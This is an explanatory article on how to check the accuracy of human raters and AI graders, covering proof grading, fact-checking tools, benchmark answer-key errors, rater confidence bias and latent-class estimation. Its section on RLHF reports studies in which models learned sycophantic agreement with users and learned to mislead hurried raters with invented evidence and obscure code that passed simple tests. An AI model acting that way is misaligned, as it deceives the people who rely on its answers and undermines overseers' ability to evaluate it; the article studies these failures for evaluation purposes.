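Grayzel also had three cheap models grade all 1,000 proofs in IMO-GradingBench, where each proof has a human mark from 0 to 7. The models passed a proof if all three gave it at least 6, and the human graders passed it if their mark was at least 6. The two verdicts differed on 121 proofs. Grayzel then gave 40 of these to GPT-5.5, a model stronger than all three, without showing it either verdict.

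| Dispute | Proofs | Re-graded | GPT-5.5 sided with the models | The same share of all disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models passed, human failed | 45 | 25 | 10 (40%) | 18 |
| Models failed, human passed | 76 | 15 | 8 (53%) | 41 |
| Both | 121 | 40 | 18 (45%) | 59 |

As with the mammograms, checking only the disputed cases can show which side is more accurate, though not how accurate either side is.

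The paper's overall figure of 45% gives too much weight to the first kind of dispute, because GPT-5.5 re-graded more than half of those proofs but only a fifth of the others. Scaling up its verdicts for each kind of dispute to cover all 121 disputed proofs gives about 59 in the models' favor and 62 in the human graders' favor. That would put the human graders ahead by three or four proofs in 1,000, but the sample is so small that the models could be right in anywhere from about a third to two-thirds of the disputes. Even if GPT-5.5 made no mistakes, either side could therefore be ahead by about four percentage points.

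GPT-5.5 surely made some mistakes, and a poor adjudicator would also produce an almost even split. Suppose it picked the correct side 55% of the time, barely better than chance. It would have sided with the models in 46% of the disputes if they were right in only 10% of them, and in 54% if they were right in 90%. The sample can't distinguish these cases. Grayzel concludes only that most of the disagreements are not clear-cut mistakes by the models, but even that depends on GPT-5.5 being much better than chance on the very proofs that divided the other graders.

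Many of the disputes may have come from the grading scale rather than the mathematics. The three models could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7. In 32 of the 45 cases where they passed a proof that the human had failed, the human mark was 4 or 5. A model that agreed with a mark of 5 would have had to round it to 6, and so pass the proof. GPT-5.5 used the same scale. When it sided with the human in these disputes, it gave 0 or 1, so it agreed that the proof should fail but disagreed about how good it was.

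Other disputes were about a convention, such as whether a contestant may cite a classical theorem without proving it. A stronger model can't work out the convention through more reasoning, because the olympiad's markers decide it. IMO-GradingBench includes a marking scheme for each problem, but Grayzel didn't give it to the three models or to GPT-5.5.

The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the human graders or the models were more accurate. A better version would let the models use the full scale, give everyone the marking scheme and have several specialists re-grade all 121 proofs without knowing who had passed them. Forty proofs are too few to distinguish a 60–40 split from an even one, but 121 would be enough.

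In the meantime, how many models must pass a proof matters more than which grader is best. Human graders had failed about one in seven of the proofs that all three models passed. When only two of the three models had to pass a proof, human graders had failed about one in four of the accepted proofs, but the models also accepted 91% of the proofs that people considered correct, up from 78%.

### What a formal proof replaces

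A proof assistant such as Lean removes the need for people to grade a proof's steps. Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and their proofs, and its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic and from results already proved. Human graders can get tired, defer to a famous author or miss a gap in a long proof, so the checker's result is more reliable than any expert's label for whether the proof is valid.

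The remaining question is whether the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, states that if n is greater than 2, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so someone who forgets to exclude it writes a false statement, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³. Lean will accept a one-line disproof of that statement, but this doesn't disprove Fermat's theorem. Other errors are harder to notice. For instance, if a statement's assumptions contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them.

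So a person still has to label a short statement, though not a long proof, and needs to know both the mathematics and Lean to do it. For a benchmark of 68 problems stated in Lean, Epoch AI took 50 statements from a Google project and had AI write the other 18. Epoch describes the 18 as fairly simple and says they passed its first review, but warns that its staff are not Lean experts and that errors may remain. If a model wrote both the statement and the proof, one misunderstanding could affect both, and Lean wouldn't detect it.

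Lean also can't check whether a theorem is worth proving. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* sorts open problems by importance using the opinions of mathematicians, especially an editorial board. As with elegance, the experts' judgement comes close to being the target itself.

Until recently, models were too weak at formal proof for it to replace much grading. In 2025, Dekoninck and colleagues compared formal and ordinary proofs on problems from an American university competition. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a correct ordinary proof for almost 83% of the problems they tested, while the best publicly available model for formal proof solved less than 19%.

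### More proofs than referees can read

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not released, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with formal proofs in Lean. According to The Next Web's report, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, OpenAI said the results without formal proofs could contain errors. Mathematicians have had the manuscripts only since that date, so nobody yet knows what share will pass peer review.

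At a week per manuscript, one referee would need about 14 years to review all 722. If they all had Lean proofs, the referee would only have to check that each formal statement matches the intended theorem, which would take 18 working weeks at an hour each. The times per manuscript are guesses, but they show why it makes sense for referees to review the manuscripts without formal proofs in full and check only the statements in the rest.

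The same referees also have other papers to review. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and that 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research.

Referees could instead read a random sample of the manuscripts that lack formal proofs. If they read 50 and found no serious errors, they could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 6% of these manuscripts contain one, but only if they catch every serious error. If they caught only one in eight, as FrontierMath's second reviewers may have done, the same result would be consistent with serious errors in nearly half of the manuscripts. An editor could estimate the share of errors that referees catch by inserting known errors into some of the manuscripts, as Ospanov and colleagues did with olympiad solutions, and counting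 how many the referees find.

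## Factual questions: check raters against evidence

Unlike a proof, a factual claim usually doesn't contain most of what a reader needs to check it. A rater has to look up whether the Leaning Tower of Pisa has eight storeys or nine, and a chatbot's answer about the tower may contain a dozen such claims. A rater who gives the whole answer a single grade can easily miss the one that is wrong, so researchers often check long answers one claim at a time.

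### Split, search and judge

The checker, a person or a program, splits the answer into single claims and rewrites each to make sense on its own, for instance by replacing "it" with "the Leaning Tower of Pisa". The checker then searches for evidence about each claim and judges whether the evidence supports it. The answer's score is usually the share of its claims that are supported.

Splitting an answer into claims also takes judgement. Schmidt, Keim and Dennig (2025), in *Dissecting Atomic Facts*, ask how many facts there are in "The dog was brown and very tall". They had people and language models split German administrative documents into facts, and the lists differed in length and detail even after several revisions of the guidelines. Two people worked on the same document in only three cases, so the study provides little evidence of how much people differ. The split affects the score.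 In the answer "The tower stands in Pisa, is made of marble and has nine storeys", two of the three claims are right, but a checker who treats the sentence as one claim will mark it wrong. A fair comparison therefore requires the rater and the model to check the same list of claims.

A fair comparison also gives raters the same evidence as the person checking them. For the dataset in *VeriTrail* (2025), hired raters judged claims using nine or ten articles, while one of the researchers had the full set. The raters' majority label became the final label for 81% of claims. For the rest, the researcher's label replaced it, sometimes because the raters had missed evidence and sometimes because the evidence was in an article they had never received, which more careful rating would not have fixed.

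### SAFE and the crowd workers

Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind automated the procedure in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024). In their system, SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), a language model splits an answer into claims, searches Google and judges each claim from the results. SAFE agreed with crowd workers' labels on 72% of about 16,000 claims from short biographies. Wei and colleagues checked a random sample of 100 disagreements on the internet themselves, and found SAFE right in 76 cases and the crowd worker right in 19. SAFE also cost less than a twentieth as much as the crowd workers.

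SAFE was ahead of the raters by 57 points on the disputed claims, which are 28% of the total, so it was about 16 points more accurate overall. Given the small sample, its overall lead was probably between 12 and 20 points. As with the mammograms, the disputed cases alone don't show how accurate either side is.

SAFE's own developers settled the disputes and may have favoured it, but only a large bias would have reversed the result. If a quarter of SAFE's 76 wins should have gone to the crowd workers, it would still lead by 57 to 38. A more serious limitation is that the crowd workers weren't experts and had checked the claims against Wikipedia, while SAFE could search the whole web. Some of its lead may therefore come from better evidence rather than better judgement.

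### Errors planted in one of two answers

Researchers can avoid settling disputes themselves by planting errors, as Ospanov and colleagues did with olympiad solutions. For *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), Findeis, Weers and colleagues at Cambridge and Apple had a language model write two answers to each of 100 factual prompts. They then changed one to three facts, such as a name or a date, in one answer of each pair and corrected any obvious errors in the other.

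Three non-expert raters chose the better answer in each pair or called a tie. When they didn't call a tie, they picked the sound answer 76.8% of the time. The best automatic systems, which used a fact-checking tool modelled on SAFE, picked it about 80% of the time.

A lead of about four points on 100 pairs is about four pairs. A system that gets 80 out of 100 right could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 71% to 87%, so the experiment can't show which side is better. How the raters are scored also matters as much as the gap. The 76.8% excludes the 18% of judgments that the raters called ties, presumably on pairs they found hard. If they had guessed on those, their accuracy would have been about 72%. However, the 76.8% is an average over individual raters. If the three made independent errors, their majority vote would be right about 86% of the time, higher than any system in the study.

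The reference standard isn't perfect either. Findeis and colleagues corrected only the errors they noticed in the supposedly sound answers, and they describe the altered answer as only "likely" to be the less accurate one. The raters were also giving preferences, so a rater who cared more about the writing than the facts would count as wrong. (Whether raters reward a confident style is a separate question.)

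Checking evidence helped less when the model did well without it. With a simple prompt, GPT-4o rose from 63% to 81% when it could use the evidence-checking tool. With a longer prompt with instructions to write its own answer first, it scored 78% without the tool and only two points more with it.

### Experts who check claims in their own field

Neither experiment used experts. For *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited specialists with PhD-level training who had each published peer-reviewed research as first author in the area they were checking. The specialists proposed research questions, AI systems wrote long reports on them, and each specialist chose the three reports they felt most confident about. The researchers hid some claims with known answers among those the specialists checked. Most of these were sentences from the reports that the researchers had altered to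 introduce an error. The specialists knew about the hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

Working alone, the experts were right about 60.8% of the hidden claims. This shows that experts miss many errors in long technical reports, but it doesn't measure their accuracy on ordinary claims. Of the 143 hidden claims, 120 contained planted errors, so someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84%. If the experts caught 55% of the planted errors and accepted 90% of the true claims, they would score about 61% on the hidden claims. At the same rates, they would score about 81% on the other claims in the test, roughly 27% of which lacked support.

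The experts then reviewed an AI agent's verdicts and evidence wherever it disagreed with them. The agent alone was right about 73% of the time, and the experts' accuracy rose to 80% after the review. Experts changed their answer 80% of the time when only the agent was right, and kept it 83% of the time when only they were right. After two more rounds with stronger agents, the experts' accuracy reached 90.9%. Some of the gain may have come just from looking at the same claims again. The three rounds of review took only about a third of the experts' total time, because fewer claims were in dispute each time.

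SAFE did poorly on the same claims. Running on GPT-4.1, a newer model than the original used, it was right 55.9% of the time. Roughly 60% of the claims had support, so approving every claim would have been more accurate. SAFE recognized only 41% of the supported claims. It reads short extracts from search results and often rejects a claim when it finds no evidence in them, but the evidence for a technical claim may be spread over a whole paper. Its success with biographies in 2024 is therefore weak evidence of how well it would do in a specialist's field.

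Huang and colleagues built a checker that reads whole documents, and it scored 83.4% with the same model. That score is probably too high, because the experts had revised the reference labels after seeing evidence from versions of this checker.

### Use model disagreement to find wrong labels

The same approach can test labels that already exist. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2025) took 160 items from each of four datasets whose labels record whether a short text is consistent with a source. Four language models each labelled every item using four different prompts, and the researchers averaged the results. Where the average differed from the dataset's label, two of the paper's authors relabelled the item without seeing either answer.

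| Dataset and task | Models disagreed with the label | Label was wrong | Share of disputes the models won |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM, summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% |
| BEGIN, dialogue | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% |
| VitaminC, fact verification | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% |
| PAWS, paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% |

When the models disagreed with the original labels, the models were right in 84 of 182 cases and the labels in 98. Across all 640 items, the labels were about two percentage points more accurate than the combined models, a gap small enough to be chance. A disagreement alone was weak evidence that a label was wrong. But when the models gave their answer a probability above 95%, more than two-thirds of the disputed labels were wrong, so a dataset owner with little time should check those labels first.

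Correcting the labels changed the models' scores considerably. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 73% to 83%, and the largest improvement on any measure was 15%. Nahum and colleagues also tested DeBERTa-v3, a smaller model they had trained on labels from the same datasets. It fell from second place to eighth out of nine, perhaps because it had learned the labels' mistakes, which the uncorrected test counted as correct.

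However, rechecking only the items on which the combined models disagree with the label favours the models. Every correction turns one of their apparent mistakes into a success, while they still get credit for agreeing with wrong labels that nobody rechecked. Their score can therefore only rise, even if their true accuracy is lower than the original score. The same caution applies to Huang and colleagues' checker, whose estimated accuracy on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, rose from 84.6% to 94.7% after a review of its disagreements with the labels.

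To correct for this, researchers can also recheck a random sample of the items on which the models and labels agree, where they may find many errors. In *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026), warning signs computed from models' answer probabilities flagged only two to four of the nine flaws that experts had identified among 373 multiple-choice questions.

Cleaning the training labels helped too. When Nahum and colleagues reversed the labels that the models most confidently rejected, a model trained on the relabeled data improved by up to 4%. Removing those items instead helped less, and reversing labels at random didn't help.

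### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

Specialists' answer keys can contain many errors outside mathematics too. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) is a benchmark of 2,500 questions written by experts in dozens of subjects. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, audited the benchmark's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions using one of those tools and independent experts. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. In their own later check, the benchmark's makers estimated the error rate at 18%.

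The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check the answer fully. The makers also wanted questions that leading models failed, which probably raised the error rate, because a model's correct answer is marked wrong when the official answer is wrong. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong official answers, and models solve 80% of the sound ones. Only 190 sound questions are kept, along with nearly all 50 faulty ones, so the error rate rises from 5% to about 21%.

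*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an Alibaba project, is the most extensive correction so far and covers every subject. It combined expert review with repeated attempts by several models. Reviewers approved 668 questions unchanged, revised and approved 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain. Many revisions changed only the accompanying explanation, which doesn't affect scores, so 1,143 is not a count of wrong official answers.

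Seven leading models scored about 8 to 11 points higher on the corrected benchmark. On the questions whose wording or answer had changed, GPT-5.2's score rose from 14% to 52%, compared with 43% on the corrected benchmark as a whole. The other six models also did better on these corrected questions than overall. One would expect this if many of those questions had seemed hard only because their official answers were wrong.

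A later audit suggests that most of the models' remaining "mistakes" in physics came from errors in the benchmark. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) examined 98 rejected answers to the benchmark's 202 text-only physics questions. It attributed 86 rejections to faulty questions or official answers, 4 to grader errors and 8 to model errors. Removing those 86 questions and correcting the grader's errors would raise the score from 51% to 93%. The audit covered only rejected answers, so it leaves out any case where a model matched a wrong official answer.

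Correcting a benchmark doesn't correct other benchmarks that have copied its questions. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that errors from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, had passed unchanged into later benchmarks, sometimes in many variants of the same question. Anyone who builds a test from an older one needs to recheck the older test's answers, including those its owners have never corrected.

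## Test whether raters reward confidence over correctness

Training a chatbot to write answers that raters approve can make the raters' mistakes more frequent, whereas errors in an answer key stay the same whatever the model does. If raters tend to accept wrong answers that sound confident, the chatbot will learn to sound confident.

### Why a bias is worse than random error

Suppose raters approve answers at the rates in this table. A hedged answer expresses doubt, as in "I'm not certain, but it may be Lima".

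| | Plain wording | Hedged wording |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 90% | 50% |
| Wrong answer | 60% | 30% |

If a model is right 70% of the time and never hedges, raters approve 81% of its answers (0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 60%). If a model is right 80% of the time and always hedges, they approve 46%. A developer who chooses between the two by approval rating will keep the less accurate one. Raters would approve 60% of the answers from a model that never hedged and was always wrong, which is more than they would approve from a model that always hedged and was always right.

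The second model perhaps deserves to lose some approval for hedging constantly, but these raters also penalize a model that hedges only when it should. A model that is right 80% of the time and expresses doubt about exactly the 20% it gets wrong receives 78% approval, but it would receive 84% if it stopped hedging. Training on these ratings would therefore teach it to leave out the warnings that users most need.

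Random errors don't have this effect. If other raters give the wrong verdict 30% of the time, however the answer is worded, the model that is right 70% of the time earns 58% approval and the one that is right 80% of the time earns 62%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 4, but the more accurate model still scores higher.

Training also changes which errors the raters see. Suppose a model makes equal numbers of obvious and subtle errors, and raters catch all the obvious ones but none of the subtle ones. If training removes only the obvious errors, the raters go from catching half of the errors to catching none, though their skill hasn't changed. Testing raters before training can therefore overestimate the share of errors they will catch afterwards.

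This kind of training is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out conditions under which biased preference data skews the reward model and then changes the chatbot's behaviour. Sycophancy here means seeking people's approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a user who is wrong.

### Confident and doubtful wording

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether a confident tone hides factual errors. The researchers had language models write product descriptions, news summaries and how-to guides, and used hidden instructions to make some answers cautious and others authoritative. Crowd workers marked the factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked 300 of the 1,500 answers themselves. The table leaves out answers where the model refused the task.

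| Instruction to the model | Answers with a factual error, according to crowd workers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers found the most errors in cautious answers and the fewest in authoritative ones, the reverse of what the researchers found. The researchers' ranking could be due to chance, because they checked only about 60 answers in each style and found roughly 6 errors in the cautious ones and 14 in the authoritative ones. It is much clearer that the crowd workers missed errors, since in authoritative answers they flagged about one for every eleven that the researchers' rate implies.

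Crowd workers had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but most can't have looked up much. They earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, and the median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical rater spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error.

Asking about facts separately from quality doesn't fully solve the problem. Hosking and colleagues also showed raters some answers that belonged to a different question. Raters correctly marked these as irrelevant, but also as less factual, even though answering the wrong question doesn't make a true statement false. The researchers suspect that raters first form an overall impression, which then influences how they judge each kind of error.

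Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found that raters preferred plain wording to emphatic wording. They searched four preference datasets used to train a public reward model, one of them synthetic, for expressions of certainty and doubt. Emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain" appeared in 2.72% of the answers raters chose and 2.95% of those they rejected. Expressions of doubt appeared in 4.47% of chosen answers and 5.02% of rejected ones. In direct comparisons, raters chose plain answers 9% more often than emphatic ones, and chose answers expressing doubt least often.

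These differences are small, and the raters may have had good reason to reject the hedged answers. When Zhou and colleagues tested nine chatbots on multiple-choice questions, hedged answers were right 32% of the time and emphatic answers were right 53% of the time. If the preference datasets have a similar pattern, a rater who judged only correctness would also reject hedged answers more often.

Their test of the reward model avoids this problem. They gave it questions about capital cities, each followed by only the opening of an answer, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and doubtful ones −1.86. No opening named a city, so correctness can't explain the differences. However, they tested one reward model, and it scored openings rather than complete answers.

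The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because both suggest that raters penalize doubt. In another experiment by Zhou and colleagues, people saw the openings of a chatbot's answers to trivia questions and decided whether to rely on the chatbot or look up the answer. When the chatbot expressed doubt, they looked up the answer about 90% of the time. They relied on plain openings, which already sound confident, nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones. The evidence that raters reward extra emphasis is weaker and may depend on whether the emphasis is an authoritative tone or a phrase like "I'm 100% certain".

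Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, separated confidence from content more strictly. They took pairs of answers from a test set that records which answer is better, and added a confidence score out of 10 to each answer. When two copies of the same answer differed only in that score, the reward models consistently favoured the copy with the higher score, whether the answer was good or bad. The models also chose the worse answer much more often when it had a high confidence score and the better answer had a low one.

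The experiment tested only reward models, so people may not share this bias. Leng and colleagues note that the data used to train reward models seldom contains confidence scores, so the models may have learned to reward assured language in general and extended this to scores, which raters rarely judged. A buyer who tests only the raters could therefore miss a bias that arises in the reward model.

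The paper also proposes training the reward model further on copies of answers with high and low confidence scores, so that it favours high confidence on answers raters chose and low confidence on those they rejected. In one test on school mathematics, this reduced the gap between a chatbot's stated confidence and its accuracy by 6.44 points and raised its accuracy by 2.73 points. But the method still relies on raters' choices, so if they approve a wrong answer, the model learns to be confident about it.

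### Agreement with the user

Raters may also favour answers that agree with the person who asked. For *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), researchers had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from a public preference dataset using 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or closer to the user's views. They then fitted a formula that predicts the rater's choice:

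P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more and 0 if neither does. Each α is that feature's weight, and σ turns the total into a probability. The formula predicted 71.3% of choices on new pairs. Matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors, but raters also favored truthful answers. No single feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points.

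Sharma and colleagues then collected 266 misconceptions and wrote up two answers to each, one that agreed with the user and one that explained why the user was wrong. Five crowd workers judged each pair without internet access. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for the misconceptions that were hardest to recognize as false. On those, the reward model Anthropic used to train its chatbot Claude 2 scored the agreeable answer higher 45% of the time.

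The test was deliberately hard, because each agreeable answer was the most convincing of 4,096 attempts. The crowd workers weren't the people who held the false belief, so they had no reason to feel flattered by an answer that agreed with it. Their mistakes show that they couldn't always tell a good argument from a bad one, not that they enjoyed being agreed with.

Another part of the study shows how much a reward model's bias can reduce truthfulness. The researchers instructed a model to agree with users, generated 4,096 answers about each misconception, and used a reward model to pick the best. For the hardest misconceptions, a perfect judge would have found a truthful answer about 75% of the time, but Claude 2's reward model picked one only about 25% of the time. It did better when the conversation began with the user asking for truthful answers, which suggests that it could detect some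 of the falsehoods but normally penalized them too little.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) find a weaker bias in the raters' own choices. They point out that agreeing with a user who is right is good behaviour, and they used a language model to judge whether users' claims were valid and how far each answer agreed with them. In the dataset that Sharma and colleagues had used, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of cases and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which has raters from five countries.

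Much of the gap came from claims that deserved agreement. But for false moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters were slightly against it (−2.3 points). The size of the bias therefore depends on who the raters are, what they rate and the instructions they get, so a figure from one dataset is weak evidence about another group of raters.

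Replacing the raters with a language model doesn't necessarily help. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small chatbot on the verdicts of automated judges. They picked values they thought were likely to cause problems, such as supportiveness and empathy. The chatbot wrongly agreed with users 2.95 points more often when the judges' instructions emphasized these values than when the instructions suppressed them.

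### Higher approval without higher accuracy

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct test of whether preference training makes wrong answers more convincing. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program. The readers saw a long passage, a question with two possible answers and a model's argument for one of them, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests.

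After training, people approved 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points more of the models' answers, but the models were hardly more accurate. On questions that a model got wrong both before and after training, readers' approval of the wrong answers rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with a reward model built for the task, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with one built from Chatbot Arena votes. Approval of wrong programs rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The trained models invented more persuasive evidence and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the simple tests the students tried.

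In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious faults in the training. The code had cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of questions were impossible to answer from what remained. The reward model was never given the passage, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% in the one setting they re-ran. They didn't repeat the human part of the study or retrain the programming model, though they found that the code had also cut short about a third of the programming problems.

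The original experiment is therefore weak evidence that ordinary preference training misleads people, but it does show that a model can learn to persuade hurried readers when nothing in its training rewards the truth. Readers had three minutes for a passage of about 5,000 tokens, which takes roughly a quarter of an hour to read. Raters who have to judge a technical answer without its sources are in a similar position.

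*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports another case in which a model's ratings rose while its answers became less honest. After preference training, over 80% of the model's answers received the top rating, an increase of 48%. On one of the paper's benchmarks, the model also produced more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims, and technically true but misleading statements.

None of these experiments tested specialists judging answers in their own field. The programming students came closest, and they approved nearly half of the wrong programs after training. Specialists' greater knowledge should help them see through a confident tone. But the specialists in the DeepFact study missed many planted errors when they worked alone, and that study didn't vary the wording. Anyone who buys expert ratings should therefore measure how much the experts they hire favor confident answers.

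### Checks a buyer of ratings can run

A buyer can test for a confidence bias with 100 questions whose answers are known for certain. For each question, the buyer writes a correct answer and a wrong one, and words each of them both plainly and with a hedge, keeping the facts and the length the same. Each rater sees only one of the four versions of each question's answer, chosen at random, and says whether it is correct.

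In the example at the start of this section, removing the hedge raised approval by 40 points for correct answers and 30 for wrong ones, or 35 on average. Making the answer correct raised approval by 30 points with plain wording and 20 with hedged wording, or 25 on average. Those raters rewarded confidence more than correctness. If raters are judging only whether an answer is correct, the wording should make no difference. If they are judging how useful it is, a correct answer may reasonably lose some approval for hedging, but a wrong answer shouldn't, because the hedge warns the user.

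With 100 ratings of each version, a 30-point gap has a margin of error of about 13 points. Detecting a 10-point gap reliably takes about 400 ratings of each version, and more if a few raters supply most of them. The same test on a reward model takes almost no effort, since a program can add the confidence scores and compare the results.

The buyer can measure how many mistakes raters catch by planting errors in test answers, as Findeis and colleagues did to test fact-checking. About half of the answers should be correct, so that a rater can't score well by rejecting everything. The errors should appear equally often in confident and hedged answers, and in long and short ones. Planted errors may be easier to spot than the ones a trained model makes, so the buyer should also include some of the model's own mistakes, found through slower checking. The buyer should repeat the test after each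 round of training.

The test should control for length separately, because Hosking and colleagues found that raters preferred longer answers until repetition became a problem. A longer answer may deserve its higher score if it contains more useful information, so the buyer can pad an answer with sentences that add no facts and see whether its approval rises. If the buyer already has comparisons with known correct answers, splitting the pairs by length is enough. If raters choose the correct answer 85% of the time when it is longer and 60% when it is shorter, length is influencing them, though long answers may also differ in other ways.

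A similar test shows whether raters reward agreement with the user. The buyer shows two groups of raters the same pair of answers, one correct and one wrong. The first group sees them after a neutral question, and the second sees them after a question in which the user states the wrong belief. Any rise in approval for the wrong answer in the second group comes from the user's stated belief.

Finally, a buyer can require raters to cite evidence for every verdict, such as the sentence in a source that supports it or the test that a program fails. This makes it harder to approve an answer on tone alone and lets a second person check the verdict quickly. Raters should find the evidence themselves, because the models in the study by Wen and colleagues sometimes made up the quotations in their arguments. They also need the option to answer "could not verify", because a rater who has to guess has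 little to judge by except how confident the answer sounds.

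## Estimate accuracy without a reference standard

Many of the checks described so far need some items with known answers, such as biopsied scans or planted errors. Without such items, one can still estimate each rater's accuracy if at least three raters label the same items and make independent errors. The AI can be one of the three. The method doesn't assume that the experts are right, so it can show that the AI is more accurate than they are.

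### Three raters and three agreement rates

Suppose two radiologists and an AI each decide whether the same scans show cancer. Half of the patients have it, and each rater is as likely to be wrong about a patient with cancer as about a healthy one. The radiologists agree with each other on 68% of scans, and each agrees with the AI on 77%.

If errors are independent but the two raters' accuracies, a and b, may differ, the earlier formula for agreement becomes

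agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

which one can rearrange as

2 × agreement − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

The term 2a − 1 is the rater's accuracy on a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfection scores 1. Call it the rater's skill. The agreement rates then give the product of each pair's skills, which is 0.36 for the two radiologists and 0.54 for each radiologist with the AI. Multiplying the two products that include the AI and dividing by the one that doesn't cancels the radiologists' skills:

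(AI's skill)² = 0.54 × 0.54 / 0.36 = 0.81

The AI's skill is therefore 0.9, which means it is right 95% of the time. Each radiologist's skill is 0.54 / 0.9 = 0.6, which means each is right 80% of the time. A developer who scored the AI against one radiologist's labels would have reported 77% accuracy.

The calculation works even if the radiologists aren't equally accurate, because one can solve for each rater's accuracy separately. But it needs a lot of scans. With 500, the radiologists' agreement rate has a margin of error of about four percentage points. If they agreed on 72% of the scans and the other two agreement rates stayed the same, the AI's estimated accuracy would be 91%. If they agreed on 64%, the estimate would be 101%, which is impossible.

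### The Dawid–Skene model

Real raters rarely make both kinds of mistake equally often. A cautious radiologist may miss few cancers but raise many false alarms. How often two such raters agree depends on what share of patients have cancer, so one has to estimate that share too. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, solved this more general problem for any number of possible labels. Statisticians call their approach a latent-class model because the true class, or label, is unobserved.

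The model has two kinds of unknown parameters. The prevalence p(c) is the share of items whose true label is c. Each rater j has a confusion matrix, a table whose entry eⱼ(c, k) is the probability that the rater answers k when the true label is c. For yes-or-no questions, the rater's sensitivity and specificity determine the whole matrix.

If yᵢⱼ is rater j's label for item i, the probability of all the observed labels, known as the likelihood, is

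L = ∏ᵢ Σ_c p(c) × ∏ⱼ eⱼ(c, yᵢⱼ)

For each item, the formula multiplies the prevalence of each possible true label by the probability that the raters would answer as they did if that label were correct, then adds up the results. That probability is the product of the raters' individual probabilities, which assumes that their errors are independent. The best estimates are the prevalences and confusion matrices that maximize L.

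If the true labels were known, one could find each rater's error rates by counting, and if the error rates were known, one could work out how probable each true label is. Dawid and Skene used an algorithm called expectation-maximization (EM), which starts from a guess and alternates between the two calculations:

- The E-step estimates the probability qᵢ(c) that item i's true label is c. It calculates p(c) × ∏ⱼ eⱼ(c, yᵢⱼ) for each possible label and divides by the total.
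- The M-step sets p(c) to the average of qᵢ(c) over all items. It sets eⱼ(c, k) to the sum of qᵢ(c) over the items that rater j labelled k, divided by its sum over all items that rater j labelled.

Take five scans. A common starting guess for the probability of cancer is the share of raters who answered yes.

| Scan | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 | AI | Starting probability of cancer | After one iteration |
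|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | 100% | 96% |
| B | yes | no | yes | 67% | 87% |
| C | no | no | yes | 33% | 27% |
| D | no | yes | no | 33% | 13% |
| E | no | no | no | 0% | 4% |

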